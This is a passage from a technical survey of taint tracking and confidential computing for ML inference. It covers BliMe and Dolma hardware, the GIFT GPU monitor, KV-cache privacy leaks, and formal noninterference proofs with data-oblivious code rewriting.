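Running a transformer on Dolma would differ from running an image classifier because the attention step, which relates each word of a prompt to the others, multiplies two matrices that both come from the user's text. One of them takes the place of the weights, so *B* is tainted as well as *A*. Dolma's rule allows this because both matrices have the same owner, and the result gets that client's tag. But a row from any other client would cause a fault, so the server couldn't stream several clients' prompts through one copy of *B*, as it can with public weights. The ResNet-50 results don't measure how much this would slow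 inference.

Attention also uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Genc and colleagues describe fixed circuits for ReLU and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values, but not for softmax. If the processor had to compute softmax on tainted scores, its code would need to follow BliMe's rules.

Among later hardware designs, DataGuard comes closest to filling the gap. Sanjaya and colleagues simulated it with two sizes of BERT, but they simulated training rather than inference, and the design relies on software on the machine that the data's owner trusts. *KNOX* (2026), which cites BliMe, proposes a hardware-assisted sandbox for generative models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists a transformer accelerator that enforces all its security properties in hardware as future work. The accelerator would be meant to stop anyone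 from copying the model's weights, so it would not necessarily protect a user's prompt from the provider. Shi and colleagues track each user's data during language-model inference, but they do so in software on ordinary GPUs.

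## Tracking user data on GPUs that serve language models

If the hospital wanted a language model to summarise a patient's notes, the model would almost certainly run on a GPU, whose many small cores run programs called kernels in parallel. ElAtali's group has not built Dolma's tags into a GPU. GIFT (Shi and colleagues, August 2026) instead tracks each user's data in software, with a small trusted monitor that runs on the server's processor. The only special hardware in the GIFT-CC variant is the trusted execution environment around the monitor and the GPU.

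### Why GPUs are harder to tag than a matrix unit

Dolma can work out who owns a result before the calculation starts, because its array always moves numbers in the same pattern. A GPU kernel can be almost any program. It can branch, read from an address it has just calculated, and combine numbers from anywhere in memory, so one tag per row may not be enough to track who owns the output. ElAtali and colleagues discuss these difficulties as future work. The hardware would have to control branches on secret data and stop kernels from using secret addresses to read memory outside the GPU's package.

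They also see a possible advantage in the large memories that GPUs have in the same package as the cores. Software controls what is copied into these memories, whereas hardware fills a processor's cache automatically. A kernel might therefore read a secret position in one of them without any timing difference that an attacker could see. A table lookup that takes *n* reads in ordinary data-oblivious code might then take one. The group has not built or tested any of this.

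The idea also depends on the GPU keeping its threads apart, and current GPUs don't always do so. Lan, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *CAMI* that GPUs are supposed to give each thread a private area of memory, but threads can also reach that area through ordinary addresses, so an attacker who can run code in the same GPU program could read or overwrite another thread's data. CAMI adds the owner's identity to the GPU's page tables and checks it against the identity of the thread making each access. Lan and colleagues tested the design in a simulator, and it covers only this thread-private memory. It isn't taint tracking, because it controls access to pages but doesn't carry the owner's identity over to what a thread computes.

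Software can track taint on existing GPUs, but kernels run much more slowly. *GPU Taint Tracking* (Hayes, Li et al., 2017) presented the first system of this kind. Its tool rewrote a kernel's machine code to also calculate a taint mark for each result. To save time, the tool skipped values that could never be secret, such as a thread's ID, and kept some marks in fast registers. These measures reduced the slowdown by an average of 87%, but on an Nvidia GTX 745 the kernels still took 3.0 times as long as normal on average and 5.7 times as long in the worst case.

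Hayes and colleagues also confirmed that data stays in a GPU's memory and registers after a kernel finishes, where a later program may be able to read it. Clearing only the tainted registers added less than 1% to running time. Three of their seven test kernels also used memory shared by groups of threads. Two of these needed that memory cleared, which added 5% to the running time of one and 13% to that of the other.

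### What the key-value cache reveals

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called the key and the value. To choose the next token, the model compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and uses the result to weight their values. The server saves the keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. In OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 400 kilobytes per token, so if the hospital's notes were 2,000 tokens long, they would need about 800 megabytes.

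The cache is as sensitive as the notes. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) showed that an attacker who has an unencrypted cache and the model's weights can recover the user's prompt. A company that runs its own model already has the weights. According to the paper, even services built on trusted execution environments often keep the cache outside the protected area, because encrypting that much data would make them too slow. The proposed defence scrambles the cache with secret matrices that the server can reverse, and usually adds less than 1% to response times.

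Reusing the cache can also leak one user's data to another. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can use the cached keys and values from the first prompt to start answering the second sooner. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attacks in which an ordinary customer uses this speed difference to reconstruct someone else's prompt. Luo and colleagues doubt that these attacks are practical against servers that reuse the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, because the attacker would have to guess a whole block at once.

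Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak but makes the server repeat work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in one collection of ChatGPT conversations, cache reuse was about 7% within a user's conversations and 25% between users. Separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% with Llama-2-70B.

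GIFT addresses a more direct leak, in which a compromised serving program points a legitimate kernel at another user's cached data. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this leak on an older version of vLLM, using a published bug to run code on the server. A simulated user called Bob received a reply greeting another user, Alice.

### Encryption around the serving program

GIFT takes advantage of how language-model servers divide their work. The serving program runs on the CPU, where it schedules requests and decides where data goes, but it doesn't need to read the text. The GPU does the calculations, using a known set of kernels with few branches.

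Shi and colleagues therefore encrypt the data instead of tracking taint inside the serving program, so the program handles only ciphertext. Taint tracking would be difficult there because vLLM combines C++ and Python, loads 244 libraries and received about 7,500 code changes in a year.

The hospital's computer splits the notes into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the hospital and the monitor hold. The serving program can queue the encrypted tokens and batch them with other users' requests. To run a kernel, it sends the monitor a request that names the owner of each input. The monitor, which has sole control of the GPU, decrypts the inputs with those owners' keys, copies them to GPU memory and launches the kernel. If the serving program names the wrong owner, the decryption fails. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it. BliMe also lets data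 out only in encrypted form, but it encrypts the data in hardware.

The serving program has to split prompts and add new tokens to the end of a sequence, so GIFT encrypts each token separately. As with BliMe's exports, repeated words must not produce repeated ciphertexts, so the monitor joins a random number *r* to each 64-bit token *t* and encrypts the resulting 128 bits with the user's key *k*:

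c = Eₖ(t ‖ r)

Two copies of the same word then look unrelated, and only the token that ends an answer stays recognisable.

### One owner for each segment

The monitor keeps one ownership record for each segment, a stretch of data in GPU memory that belongs to one user, rather than one for every number. For example, when the server processes 32 requests together, each request may have its own row in a matrix, and the monitor then needs 32 records however long the rows are. In the KV cache, it records one owner for each block of keys and values. The model's weights have a special owner that marks them as parameters.

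For each block of GPU memory, the monitor stores the starting address, the data's shape and the dimensions that determine ownership. It rejects any kernel that would read memory that has no owner. When the server releases a block, the monitor deletes the block's ownership records, so the next user can't read the kind of leftover data that Hayes and colleagues found.

### Rules prepared in advance

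The monitor also needs a description of how each kernel moves data between segments, which Shi and colleagues prepare before the server starts. A developer reads the kernel's source code and draws a graph of which output segments depend on which input segments. The developer then uses scripts to help translate the kernel from CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs, into C++.

A tool called KLEE checks the graph by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs at once. KLEE looks for any information flow in the translated kernel that the graph leaves out.

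The checked graph gives a short rule, which the monitor applies each time the serving program asks for that kernel. The monitor:

- matches the addresses in the request to its ownership records
- checks that the data has the expected shape
- checks that separate inputs and outputs don't overlap in memory, unless the kernel is meant to overwrite its input
- confirms that anything the kernel uses as weights belongs to the model
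- confirms that the user data behind each output segment has a single owner, and gives the output to that owner

If any check fails, the monitor refuses to launch the kernel.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the saving with a kernel that takes a matrix *I* with *B* rows and *H* columns. It adds a bias vector *b*, which is part of the model, to every row, and then applies ReLU:

O[i, j] = max(0, I[i, j] + b[j])

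Conventional tracking would follow seven instructions for each number, or 7·B·H operations in all. GIFT checks once that *b* belongs to the model, reads the owner of each of the *B* input rows, and writes the owner of each of the *B* output rows:

1 + B + B = 2B + 1

For 32 rows of 4,096 numbers, this reduces 917,504 operations to 65. The length of the rows doesn't matter because all the numbers in a row have the same owner. ReLU may replace some of them with zero, but the results stay in the same row. In the group's measurements, kernels with larger weights took longer to run, but the monitor spent the same amount of time on the rule.

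### Tracking while the GPU works

The monitor applies these rules on the processor, so it adds no instructions to the kernels. It checks each kernel just before launching it, then starts the next check while the GPU works. The ownership records can therefore be updated before the data in GPU memory changes. This is safe when the checks and the kernels follow the same order, because each check uses the records that will be correct when its kernel runs. Before any data leaves the GPU, the monitor waits for the copy to finish so that it encrypts the data with the right owner's key.

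Modern servers make this tracking harder because they use several GPU streams, which are queues of work that can run at the same time. For example, one stream might compute the hospital's answer from its cache while another overwrites that cache with a second user's data. The records would list the answer as the hospital's even though it contained the other user's data.

To prevent such races, the monitor records which kernels last read and wrote each segment. Before launching a kernel that reads a segment, it makes sure that any kernel writing to that segment from another stream has finished. Before launching a kernel that writes to a segment, it also makes sure that any kernels reading it from other streams have finished. Kernels that use different segments can still run at the same time. Shi and colleagues found that this finer control gave 12% higher throughput than a simpler method that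 blocked all but one stream whenever a race was possible.

Some rules also depend on tables in GPU memory that list the cache blocks for each request. The monitor keeps its own copies of these tables, because fetching them would require waiting for earlier kernels to finish. Keeping copies increased throughput by 50% in the group's tests.

When a GPU runs short of memory, the server moves part of the KV cache to CPU memory. GIFT puts it in the monitor's memory, which the serving program can't read, so GIFT doesn't need to encrypt it. When the blocks return to the GPU, the monitor restores their ownership records. In one test, this arrangement cut GIFT's throughput loss from 11% to 1.9%. In GIFT-CC, the monitor's memory is also inside the trusted execution environment, so the cloud provider can't read it. If there is enough of this memory, GIFT-CC avoids the exposure that Luo and colleagues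 describe.

### Results

Shi and colleagues added GIFT to two serving programs, vLLM and DistServe, changing fewer than 120 lines of code in each. DistServe can use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on vLLM, and OPT models with 13, 30 and 66 billion on DistServe. The workloads were ChatGPT conversations, programming tasks and summaries of long documents.

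The GIFT tests ran on a server with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. The GIFT-CC tests used a single H100, which was not enough for the 66- and 72-billion-parameter models. The table shows the largest loss of throughput in each set of tests.

| Test | Loss against an unprotected server | Loss against a server already using confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT on vLLM | 4.1% | Not applicable |
| GIFT on DistServe | 2.3% | Not applicable |
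| GIFT-CC on vLLM | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC on DistServe | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the 10.7% loss to the extra traffic between the processor and the GPU, which Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts. GIFT's tracking adds only a small part of GIFT-CC's overhead.

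Under the same response-time targets, GIFT reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by up to 5%, and GIFT-CC reduced it by up to 7%. The monitor and its supporting software used at most about 1.24 extra processor cores and 130 megabytes of memory.

These costs are low enough for a commercial service, but they could be higher under other conditions. Shi and colleagues note that their GIFT-CC tests moved little of the KV cache between the GPU and the processor. In Yin and Wang's tests, Nvidia's confidential mode slowed a mixture-of-experts model the most, and Shi and colleagues did not measure a model of that type.

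The tests also don't appear to include the slowdown from giving up cache reuse between users. GIFT can't reuse one user's cached prompt for another because it requires private data to have a single owner. Shi and colleagues don't list such reuse among the features they turned on, so a provider that depends on it might lose more speed than the table shows.

GIFT's library has rules for 29 families of kernels, grouped by how they move data. These rules also cover Llama-3, Gemma-2, GPT-2 and Phi-3 models. All the models Shi and colleagues name date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model would need new rules if it used different kernels.

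### The security argument

Shi and colleagues argue for GIFT's security case by case, without a formal proof. An attacker who takes over the serving program and searches its memory finds only ciphertext. The unencrypted data is in the monitor's memory and on the GPU. The attacker cannot reach either because of the separation between virtual machines in GIFT and the trusted execution environment in GIFT-CC.

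The attacker could also ask the monitor to run a kernel that combines the hospital's data with the attacker's own. The monitor would reject the request because the inputs have different owners. Moving the hospital's data through a series of permitted kernels wouldn't help either, because the monitor would record the hospital as the owner of every copy and encrypt the final result with the hospital's key.

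GIFT-CC's monitor is 5,600 lines of Rust and offers the serving program only 32 functions. This makes it much easier to inspect than vLLM, which has 3.6 million lines of code including its supporting libraries. The client also has to trust the other software inside the trusted execution environment, which includes about a million lines of a reduced Linux kernel, 1.4 million lines of the CUDA driver, and the CUDA runtime, whose size is not public. Nvidia's confidential computing already requires this other software, and GIFT-CC adds the monitor to it.

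Shi and colleagues defend this larger base partly by saying that CUDA has had no publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in the past decade. This is only modestly reassuring because outsiders can't read the runtime's source code. For the same reason, Gu and colleagues had to leave open whether CUDA's own data path is secure.

Plain GIFT, which also relies on the server's operating system and hypervisor, would suit a hospital that trusts the cloud firm but worries about other users or an intruder in the serving program. A hospital that doesn't trust the cloud firm would need GIFT-CC.

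### Where GIFT's protection stops

The monitor is only as reliable as its rules, which people still make partly by hand. Developers need to do this only once for each kernel and can reuse the rules across models. However, KLEE checks a C++ translation of the kernel, so a translation mistake could hide a data flow that exists on the GPU. Shi and colleagues want to automate the process, but they say no complete symbolic-execution tool or translator for CUDA exists yet.

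Some kernels don't have public source code. Developers would then have to run the kernel on sample inputs and infer an approximate rule, which could miss a flow that the samples didn't trigger. Wan, Tan and Tian describe NVLift, a tool that is not part of GIFT but could help. It translates Nvidia's largely undocumented GPU machine code into LLVM's intermediate representation, a form that many program-analysis tools accept.

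GIFT also assumes that the serving program never needs to change the content of users' data. If a new feature had to change it, the provider would have to move that work into the monitor, which would add to the code that clients must trust.

Both versions exclude side channels from their threat models. The monitor allows a kernel to branch on the hospital's data or use it to choose a memory address, as long as the result still belongs to the hospital. BliMe would raise a fault in both cases. Shi and colleagues also exclude denial-of-service attacks.

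### GIFT's segments and Dolma's rows

GIFT and Dolma both save work by tracking ownership for groups of numbers and working out the owner of a result before the calculation starts. They can do this because the way data will move is known in advance, from the fixed wiring of the array in Dolma and from developers' analysis of each kernel in GIFT.

GIFT's rules are software, so it can cover more kinds of calculation. In attention, for example, one kernel can process several users' requests in a single run because the rule matches each request with its own cache blocks. Dolma would have to process each user's attention separately.

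GIFT's disadvantage is that its tags exist only in the monitor's records. Sanjaya and colleagues point out that software taint tracking in general depends on a trusted, privileged layer to carry the taint. If GIFT's monitor has a wrong rule, nothing in the GPU can catch the error. Dolma's tags travel with the data in hardware, and no software can change them.

| | BliMe with Dolma | GIFT | GIFT-CC |
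|---|---|---|---|
| Data that shares one owner in the accelerator | A row as wide as the array | A segment of any length | A segment of any length |
| What works out a result's owner | A circuit beside the array | The monitor | The monitor, in a confidential virtual machine |
| Leaks through timing and memory addresses | Blocked | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software the client must trust | Attestation software only | Monitor, CUDA, operating system and hypervisor | Monitor, CUDA and a reduced Linux |
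| Largest model tested | ResNet-50, an image classifier | Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters |

A hospital that needs a language model today could use GIFT's approach on GPUs already on sale, whereas Dolma would need a new chip. With GIFT-CC, the hospital would have to trust Nvidia's software as well as its hardware, and the GPU's processing time might reveal something about the patient notes.

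## What has been formally proved

Shi and colleagues argue for GIFT's security case by case. For BliMe, ElAtali's group also wrote a machine-checked proof. Tests on the prototype can't establish secrecy, because a leak may need a sequence of instructions that nobody tried. The proof covers every sequence, but only for the machine it describes, which is much simpler than the BOOM processor.

According to ElAtali, Lachlan Gunn of Aalto University conceived the original proof and wrote it in F*, a programming language in which theorems are written alongside the code. The checker accepts a file only if every theorem in it has a complete proof.

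### The non-leakage property

Imagine two copies of the server that are identical except for the hospital's scan. A certain pixel is 180 in one copy and 20 in the other, and has tag 7 in both. ElAtali and colleagues call two such states equivalent, written s₁ ≡ s₂, if they have:

- the same program counter
- the same addresses in the cache
- the same taint tag on every register and every word of memory
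- the same value in every untainted register and word

Let P(s) be the state of the machine one step after state s. The property they prove is

for all s₁ and s₂: s₁ ≡ s₂ ⇒ P(s₁) ≡ P(s₂)

In words, if two states differ only in tainted values, they still differ only in tainted values after any step.

Suppose the program adds a public weight of 5 to the pixel. The copies now contain 185 and 25, both with tag 7, so they are still equivalent. If the program could branch on whether the pixel is brighter than 128, the copies would execute different instructions and their program counters would differ. BliMe's rules keep the copies equivalent by raising a fault in both, which sends them to the same address.

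The property holds over any number of steps, because each step starts from the equivalent states that the last one left. An attacker who sees everything except the tainted values therefore sees the same thing whichever scan of a given length the hospital sent. The scan's length is not hidden, because a larger scan taints more words, so the two copies would have different tags from the start and the property would not apply.

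The property is also why the client needn't trust the software. A program is data in memory, so "all states" includes starting states with any possible program, even a hostile operating system.

Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. In 2014, before BliMe, Hriţcu, Pichardie and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of it for a model of SAFE, a computer design with programmable hardware tags. Their proof covered the hardware and key parts of its operating system, whereas BliMe's covers only the hardware.

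### Proving it with zeros

Comparing every possible pair of states directly would be awkward, so the source code, *Low-level CPU model*, uses an operation called redaction, which replaces every tainted value with zero and keeps its tag. Any state is equivalent to its redaction. Two equivalent states have the same redaction because they differ only in the values that redaction erases.

It is then enough to prove that an instruction has an equivalent effect on a state and on its redaction. For an instruction with effect *f*, the general result follows in three steps:

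f(s₁) ≡ f(redact(s₁)) = f(redact(s₂)) ≡ f(s₂)

This makes precise ElAtali's remark that timing a program on BliMe reveals no more than timing the same program with an array of zeroes as input.

### How the model represents a processor

The model's machine state consists of a program counter, registers, memory and a list of the addresses in the cache. Each register and memory word contains a 64-bit number that is either public or tainted, and a tainted number also has an eight-bit tag for its owner. At each step, the machine fetches the instruction at the program counter. If that instruction is tainted, the machine jumps to a fault handler at address 0 instead of executing it.

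Otherwise, three functions determine what happens:

- The instruction decoder turns the instruction into an operation, a list of input registers and a list of output registers.
- The instruction semantics take the operation and its inputs, with their tags, and compute the results. They also decide whether to fault and which loads and stores to perform.
- The cache policy takes the current list of cached addresses and one load or store, and returns a new list.

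ElAtali and colleagues call the instruction semantics safe if any two equivalent sets of inputs either both cause a fault, or both run without one and produce equivalent results and the same loads and stores at the same addresses. Their main theorem is that safe instruction semantics make the whole machine safe, with any decoder and any cache policy.

The decoder can't leak anything because it receives only public instructions, which are the same in both copies of the server. The cache policy, which determines what the cache keeps, uses only addresses. If the semantics are safe, both copies request the same addresses in the same order, so any fixed policy leaves the same addresses in both caches. Designers can therefore change the policy without repeating the proof. A policy that used the data itself would fall outside the model, so the theorem would not cover it.

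### The eight-instruction example

To apply the general theorem to an instruction set, one only has to prove that the set's semantics are safe. ElAtali and colleagues did this for a small example set of eight instructions, which follows BliMe's basic rule for tagging results. Most of the instructions also have a rule of their own.

| Instruction | What it does | Special rule |
|---|---|---|
| LOAD | Copies memory to a register | Fault if the address is tainted |
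| STORE | Copies a register to memory | Fault if the address is tainted |
| BZ | Branches if a value is zero | Fault if the value is tainted |
| ADD | Adds | None |
| SUB | Subtracts | Public zero if both inputs are the same register |
| XOR | Exclusive-or | Public zero if both inputs are the same register |
| MUL | Multiplies | Public zero if one input is a public zero |
| AND | Bitwise AND | Public zero if one input is a public zero |

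The last four rules remove taint without encryption, so a mistake in one of them could release a secret. The multiplication rule, for example, is safe only when the zero is public, such as a zero weight in the classifier. If it also applied to tainted zeros, a black pixel would give a public result and a grey pixel would give a result with tag 7. Software can check tags, so it could learn whether the pixel was black. The two copies would no longer have the same tags, and F* would reject the proof.

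The example confirms that the rules, including these exceptions, are consistent with the property. A full RISC-V processor has many more instructions, and someone would have to prove each one safe.

### Adding an accelerator

The original model had no place for Dolma, because its instructions compute on registers and an accelerator reads and writes memory directly. For the Dolma paper, ElAtali and colleagues extended the model by treating an accelerator as a function *f* that takes a list of words from memory and returns a list of words to write back. The accelerator is safe if, for any two lists of inputs *a* and *b*,

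a ≡ b ⇒ f(a) ≡ f(b)

If two sets of inputs to an accelerator differ only in their tainted values, the outputs may differ only in their tainted values. The group proved that adding any accelerator that meets this condition keeps the whole machine safe.

An extended version of the eight-instruction example includes a model of Dolma, which multiplies two matrices and adds a third. If any input is tainted, the model taints the entire output. That rule makes safety easy to prove. When no input is tainted, equivalent inputs are identical, so their results are too. When any input is tainted, the results may differ, but they are entirely tainted.

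The real Dolma tags each output row separately. The proof doesn't cover this row-by-row tracking, the queue that carries the tags past the array, or the two-cycle writes to the scratchpad, which are the parts of the design where a mistake seems most likely. The safety condition also covers only the accelerator's outputs, so an accelerator could satisfy it and still leak information through its running time. The proof assumes that Gemmini's timing is fixed.

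### What the proof leaves out

The proof for BliMe covers a "simplified model ISA" (instruction set architecture), as Asokan's project page states in one place. Elsewhere, the page less accurately describes it as a proof "of BliMe extensions". ElAtali and colleagues write that they would ideally have analysed a model extracted from a real processor's design, but that this would be a major project in itself.

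In the model, every instruction takes one step and finishes before the next begins. The model can therefore detect a leak that changes which instructions run or which addresses they use. It cannot represent a division that takes longer for some numbers than for others, or a speculative instruction that starts on a wrong guess and leaves a trace. The BliMe processor has rules for both cases, but the argument that they work is informal. ElAtali and colleagues say that analysing these cases would take a more detailed model, specific to each processor.

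The machine-checked proof also excludes the encryption engine. The ciphertext of an exported result is public and depends on the secret, so two copies of the server with different scans would produce different ciphertexts and stop being equivalent. The secrecy of imports and exports depends instead on the encryption and key agreement being secure, which the group assumes.

Finally, the group assumes that devices connected to the processor, such as a network card, don't expose tainted data.

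### Separate clients and untrusted devices

Sadri Sinaki and Gunn addressed the assumption about devices in a poster from June 2024. The earlier model had one processor and represented an accelerator as an instruction that the processor waited for. Their model represents a system-on-chip in which several components share memory and some don't enforce BliMe's rules. A firewall between these untrusted components and the rest of the system keeps the system safe.

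The same poster corrects the definition of safety to cover leaks between clients. Suppose an instruction copied the hospital's pixel into a word with tag 12, another client's tag. The two copies of the server would then have 180 and 20 in that word, with the same tag. The old definition lets tainted values differ, so this instruction would count as safe, although client 12 could export the word and read the pixel. None of the eight instructions does this, but the old theorem would not have ruled it out. The new definition also requires that, for every client, the leakage after the step is the same in both copies.

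The proof applies only to a model. Sadri Sinaki and Gunn next aimed to generate a hardware design directly from that model, so that the circuit would have the properties they had proved.

### Proofs about circuits

A proof about a model of a processor can miss flaws in its circuit. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checked the circuit design of CHERIoT Ibex, a small processor with CHERI's protected pointers, and found three security bugs. One could allow a timing attack similar to Meltdown, a 2018 attack that used speculation to read protected memory. Earlier methods could not detect this bug because they compared the processor with its instruction set, and the processor still gave correct answers. BliMe's F* proof also works at the level of instructions, so it would miss a flaw of this kind.

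Other researchers have verified part of what BliMe assumes about BOOM. BliMe's designers need to know which instructions take the same time whatever the data, so that they can apply its timing rule. *H-Houdini* (2025) presented VeloCT, a tool that proves this for a list of instructions on a processor's circuit design. VeloCT took under ten seconds to verify Rocket, a simple in-order processor, and was 2,880 times as fast as the previous best method. It was also the first tool to verify every size of BOOM, and the quickest of those proofs took about seven minutes. The proofs cover the ordinary BOOM, without BliMe's tags, so they support the timing assumption but don't check the tag circuits.

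*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) tests BOOM for the same property by adding taint-tracking logic to a simulation and running random sequences of safe instructions. Unlike a proof, this testing can miss a leak that the sequences don't trigger.

Arm and Intel offer processor modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has a similar standard. But *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) points out that these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, so a proof for a commercial chip couldn't rely on them alone.

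*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) is the closest published work to a full circuit-level proof with speculation. It presents a processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts, and proves both that the processor computes correctly and that its timing doesn't leak secrets. The proof covers, clock cycle by clock cycle, the design from which a manufacturer could make the chip.

Their property compares two descriptions of the same program. Let *I* be the list of events that the instruction set allows to leak, such as memory addresses and branch decisions, and let *C* be what an observer sees of the chip in each cycle. For any public data *p* and any two secrets *x* and *y*,

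if I(p, x) = I(p, y), then C(p, x) = C(p, y)

If the program's memory addresses and branches don't depend on the secret, then neither does any timing an observer could measure on the chip.

The specification by Lau and colleagues requires that any choice the instruction set leaves to the processor depend only on public information. Their example is an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its work. An instruction set usually lets the processor choose exactly when to respond. A chip that responded at once only when a secret bit was 1 would follow the instruction set and still reveal the bit, so proving that its answers are correct would not be enough.

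Granite's guarantee would not protect the hospital from a hostile provider, because it depends on how the program behaves. Its processor has no taint tags and would run a program that branches on the scan. BliMe would stop that program. Lau and colleagues instead check the program in advance with a verified analysis tool, which they used to prove that a complete system of their processor and a Salsa20 encryption program does not leak secrets. Checking in advance suits code that the client can inspect.

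The processor is also small, with a minimal instruction set and a single thread, and it can't change its program while running. The proof doesn't cover chips whose parts run on different clocks. Lau and colleagues say that none of the proposed hardware defences they cite against Spectre and similar attacks has a verified circuit.

Language models are helping to speed up circuit proofs. In *SLED-IFV* (September 2026), a language model divides a proof about information flow in a circuit into smaller ones, and a conventional solver decides whether each is valid. A mistake by the model can waste time but can't make the solver accept a false proof. Across nine circuits, the method reduced solving times by up to 603 times and completed two proofs that had previously run for 12 hours without finishing. The researchers did not try it on BliMe's modified BOOM or on Dolma, and neither has a published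 circuit-level proof.

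## Which inference software can run under the rules

BliMe stops a program that would leak the hospital's scan, and the hospital then gets no diagnosis. The provider therefore has to supply data-oblivious code, and most existing software isn't written that way.

ElAtali lists six things that a program must not do with tainted data:

1. use it to decide which instructions run next
2. use it as the address of a jump or branch
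3. use it in the address of a load or store, including as an index into a table
4. give it to an instruction whose running time depends on the value
5. combine it with data that has another client's tag
6. write it to a device such as a screen, disk or network card

These requirements follow from the processor's rule table. They don't affect code that handles only public data, so a provider could probably keep its software for loading models and scheduling requests. Cryptographic code that already avoids side channels should also run. ElAtali's group confirmed this for one case by running a stream cipher from the TweetNaCl library with a tainted key.

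BliMe is stricter than ordinary constant-time programming. *BliMe Linter* (ElAtali, Duan and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of code that some programmers allow but that faults under BliMe. The first branches on a secret, with both paths taking the same time. The second reads a table at intervals of one cache line, the block of memory that a cache loads at once, and uses the secret to choose the position within each line. Both fault because the hardware checks each instruction separately and can't rely on the program's overall design.

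### Finding the largest number

An image classifier scores each label, and the program then picks the label with the highest score. One of the programs that Yu and colleagues used to test OISA does this on a secret array. It checks each number in turn, and if the number is larger than the largest so far, it saves the number and its position.

On BliMe, the program can load the number because *i* is a public counter. It can also make the comparison, which gives a tainted 1 or 0. It faults when it branches on that result, because its running time would otherwise depend on how often it found a new maximum.

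A data-oblivious version saves something at every position. If *g* is the result of the comparison, *v* the current number, *m* the largest so far and *k* its position, the program computes

m ← g·v + (1 − g)·m

k ← g·i + (1 − g)·k

For the scores 3, 7 and 5, *g* is 1, 1 and 0, so *m* becomes 3, then becomes 7, then stays at 7. The processor runs the same instructions for any three scores.

The final position is tainted even though every *i* was public, because it depends partly on *g*. Under the rules, the program therefore couldn't use the position to look up the word "pneumonia" in a list of labels. It would have to export the position in encrypted form, and the hospital's computer would look up the word.

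### Checking code before it runs

Finding violations by hand is slow, so ElAtali's group built the BliMe Linter, a set of compiler extensions that looks for them without running the program. The developer marks the secret variables in the source code. The linter follows the taint through the program according to the hardware's rules and lists the instructions that would break those rules. It uses an existing analysis tool, SVF, to work out which values can affect which others.

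A processor tracks exactly which values are tainted as a program runs, but the linter has to account for every way the program could run. No tool can do this exactly for all programs, so the linter errs toward marking too many values as tainted. To reduce these false positives, it copies functions that receive both secret and public data. If a program uses the same addition function for pixels and for public numbers, separate copies keep the pixels' taint from spreading to the public results.

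A violation in the linter's list may therefore be a false alarm. An empty list is meant to guarantee that the program will run on BliMe. For this, ElAtali and colleagues assume that SVF finds every direct flow of data, but SVF's developers don't promise that it does. The linter also has to analyze all the code. In one test, it missed a violation because it lost track of the taint when the program called a precompiled library function for absolute values. A missed violation could crash the provider's program, but it wouldn't expose the scan, because the processor would still raise a fault.

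The linter mostly doesn't follow taint past a branch that breaks the rules, so developers have to fix the violations it finds and rerun it until it finds none.

The group compared the linter's results with those of a simulated BliMe processor that recorded violations and kept running. The table shows some of the programs.

| Program | Branches, linter | Branches, simulator | Memory accesses, linter | Memory accesses, simulator |
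|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary search | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Data mining (freqmine) | 131 | 119 | 196 | 541 |
| TensorFlow Lite image classification | 13,101 | 27 | 4,047 | 1 |

The matrix multiplication and neural-network programs followed the rules without changes. The linter undercounted the data-mining program's memory violations because of precompiled library functions.

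TensorFlow Lite is Google's software for running models on small devices, and its image classifier is the test closest to the hospital's case. The program has about 1.15 million lines of code. The simulator found 28 violations, and 17 of the 27 branches came from standard functions that return the larger or smaller of two numbers. A programmer can replace these with arithmetic, as in the find-maximum example. Seventeen of the 28 violations were in TensorFlow's matrix multiplication library, and a server with Dolma might avoid some of these by multiplying matrices on the accelerator. The accelerator also computes ReLU in a fixed circuit.

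The linter worked poorly on a program of this size. The first attempt ran for more than 70 hours and used over 110 GB of memory before it ran out of resources. With function copying turned off, it finished in about 24 hours and used about 80 GB, but it marked far too much data as tainted, leaving a developer 17,148 places to check. The simulator's list of 28 violations is much more useful, but it covers only the code that ran and doesn't follow taint through a forbidden branch, so more violations could appear once a developer fixes those.

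### Rewriting code automatically

The linter reports problems but doesn't fix them. Constantine, an earlier set of compiler extensions, makes programs data-oblivious by having them execute both paths of any branch on a secret and read all of any table that a secret indexes.

ElAtali and colleagues identify two obstacles to using Constantine on BliMe. One is that, to save time, Constantine reads only one entry from each cache line of a table and uses the secret to choose which one, but BliMe forbids this. A version for BliMe would have to read every entry, which would take 16 times as many reads if a cache line held 16 entries.

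Constantine also relies on an instruction in Intel and AMD processors that chooses between two values without branching. The RISC-V processor that BliMe extends has no such instruction, so the compiler would turn the choice back into a branch, which would cause a fault. The compiler would need special handling to make the choice with arithmetic instead.

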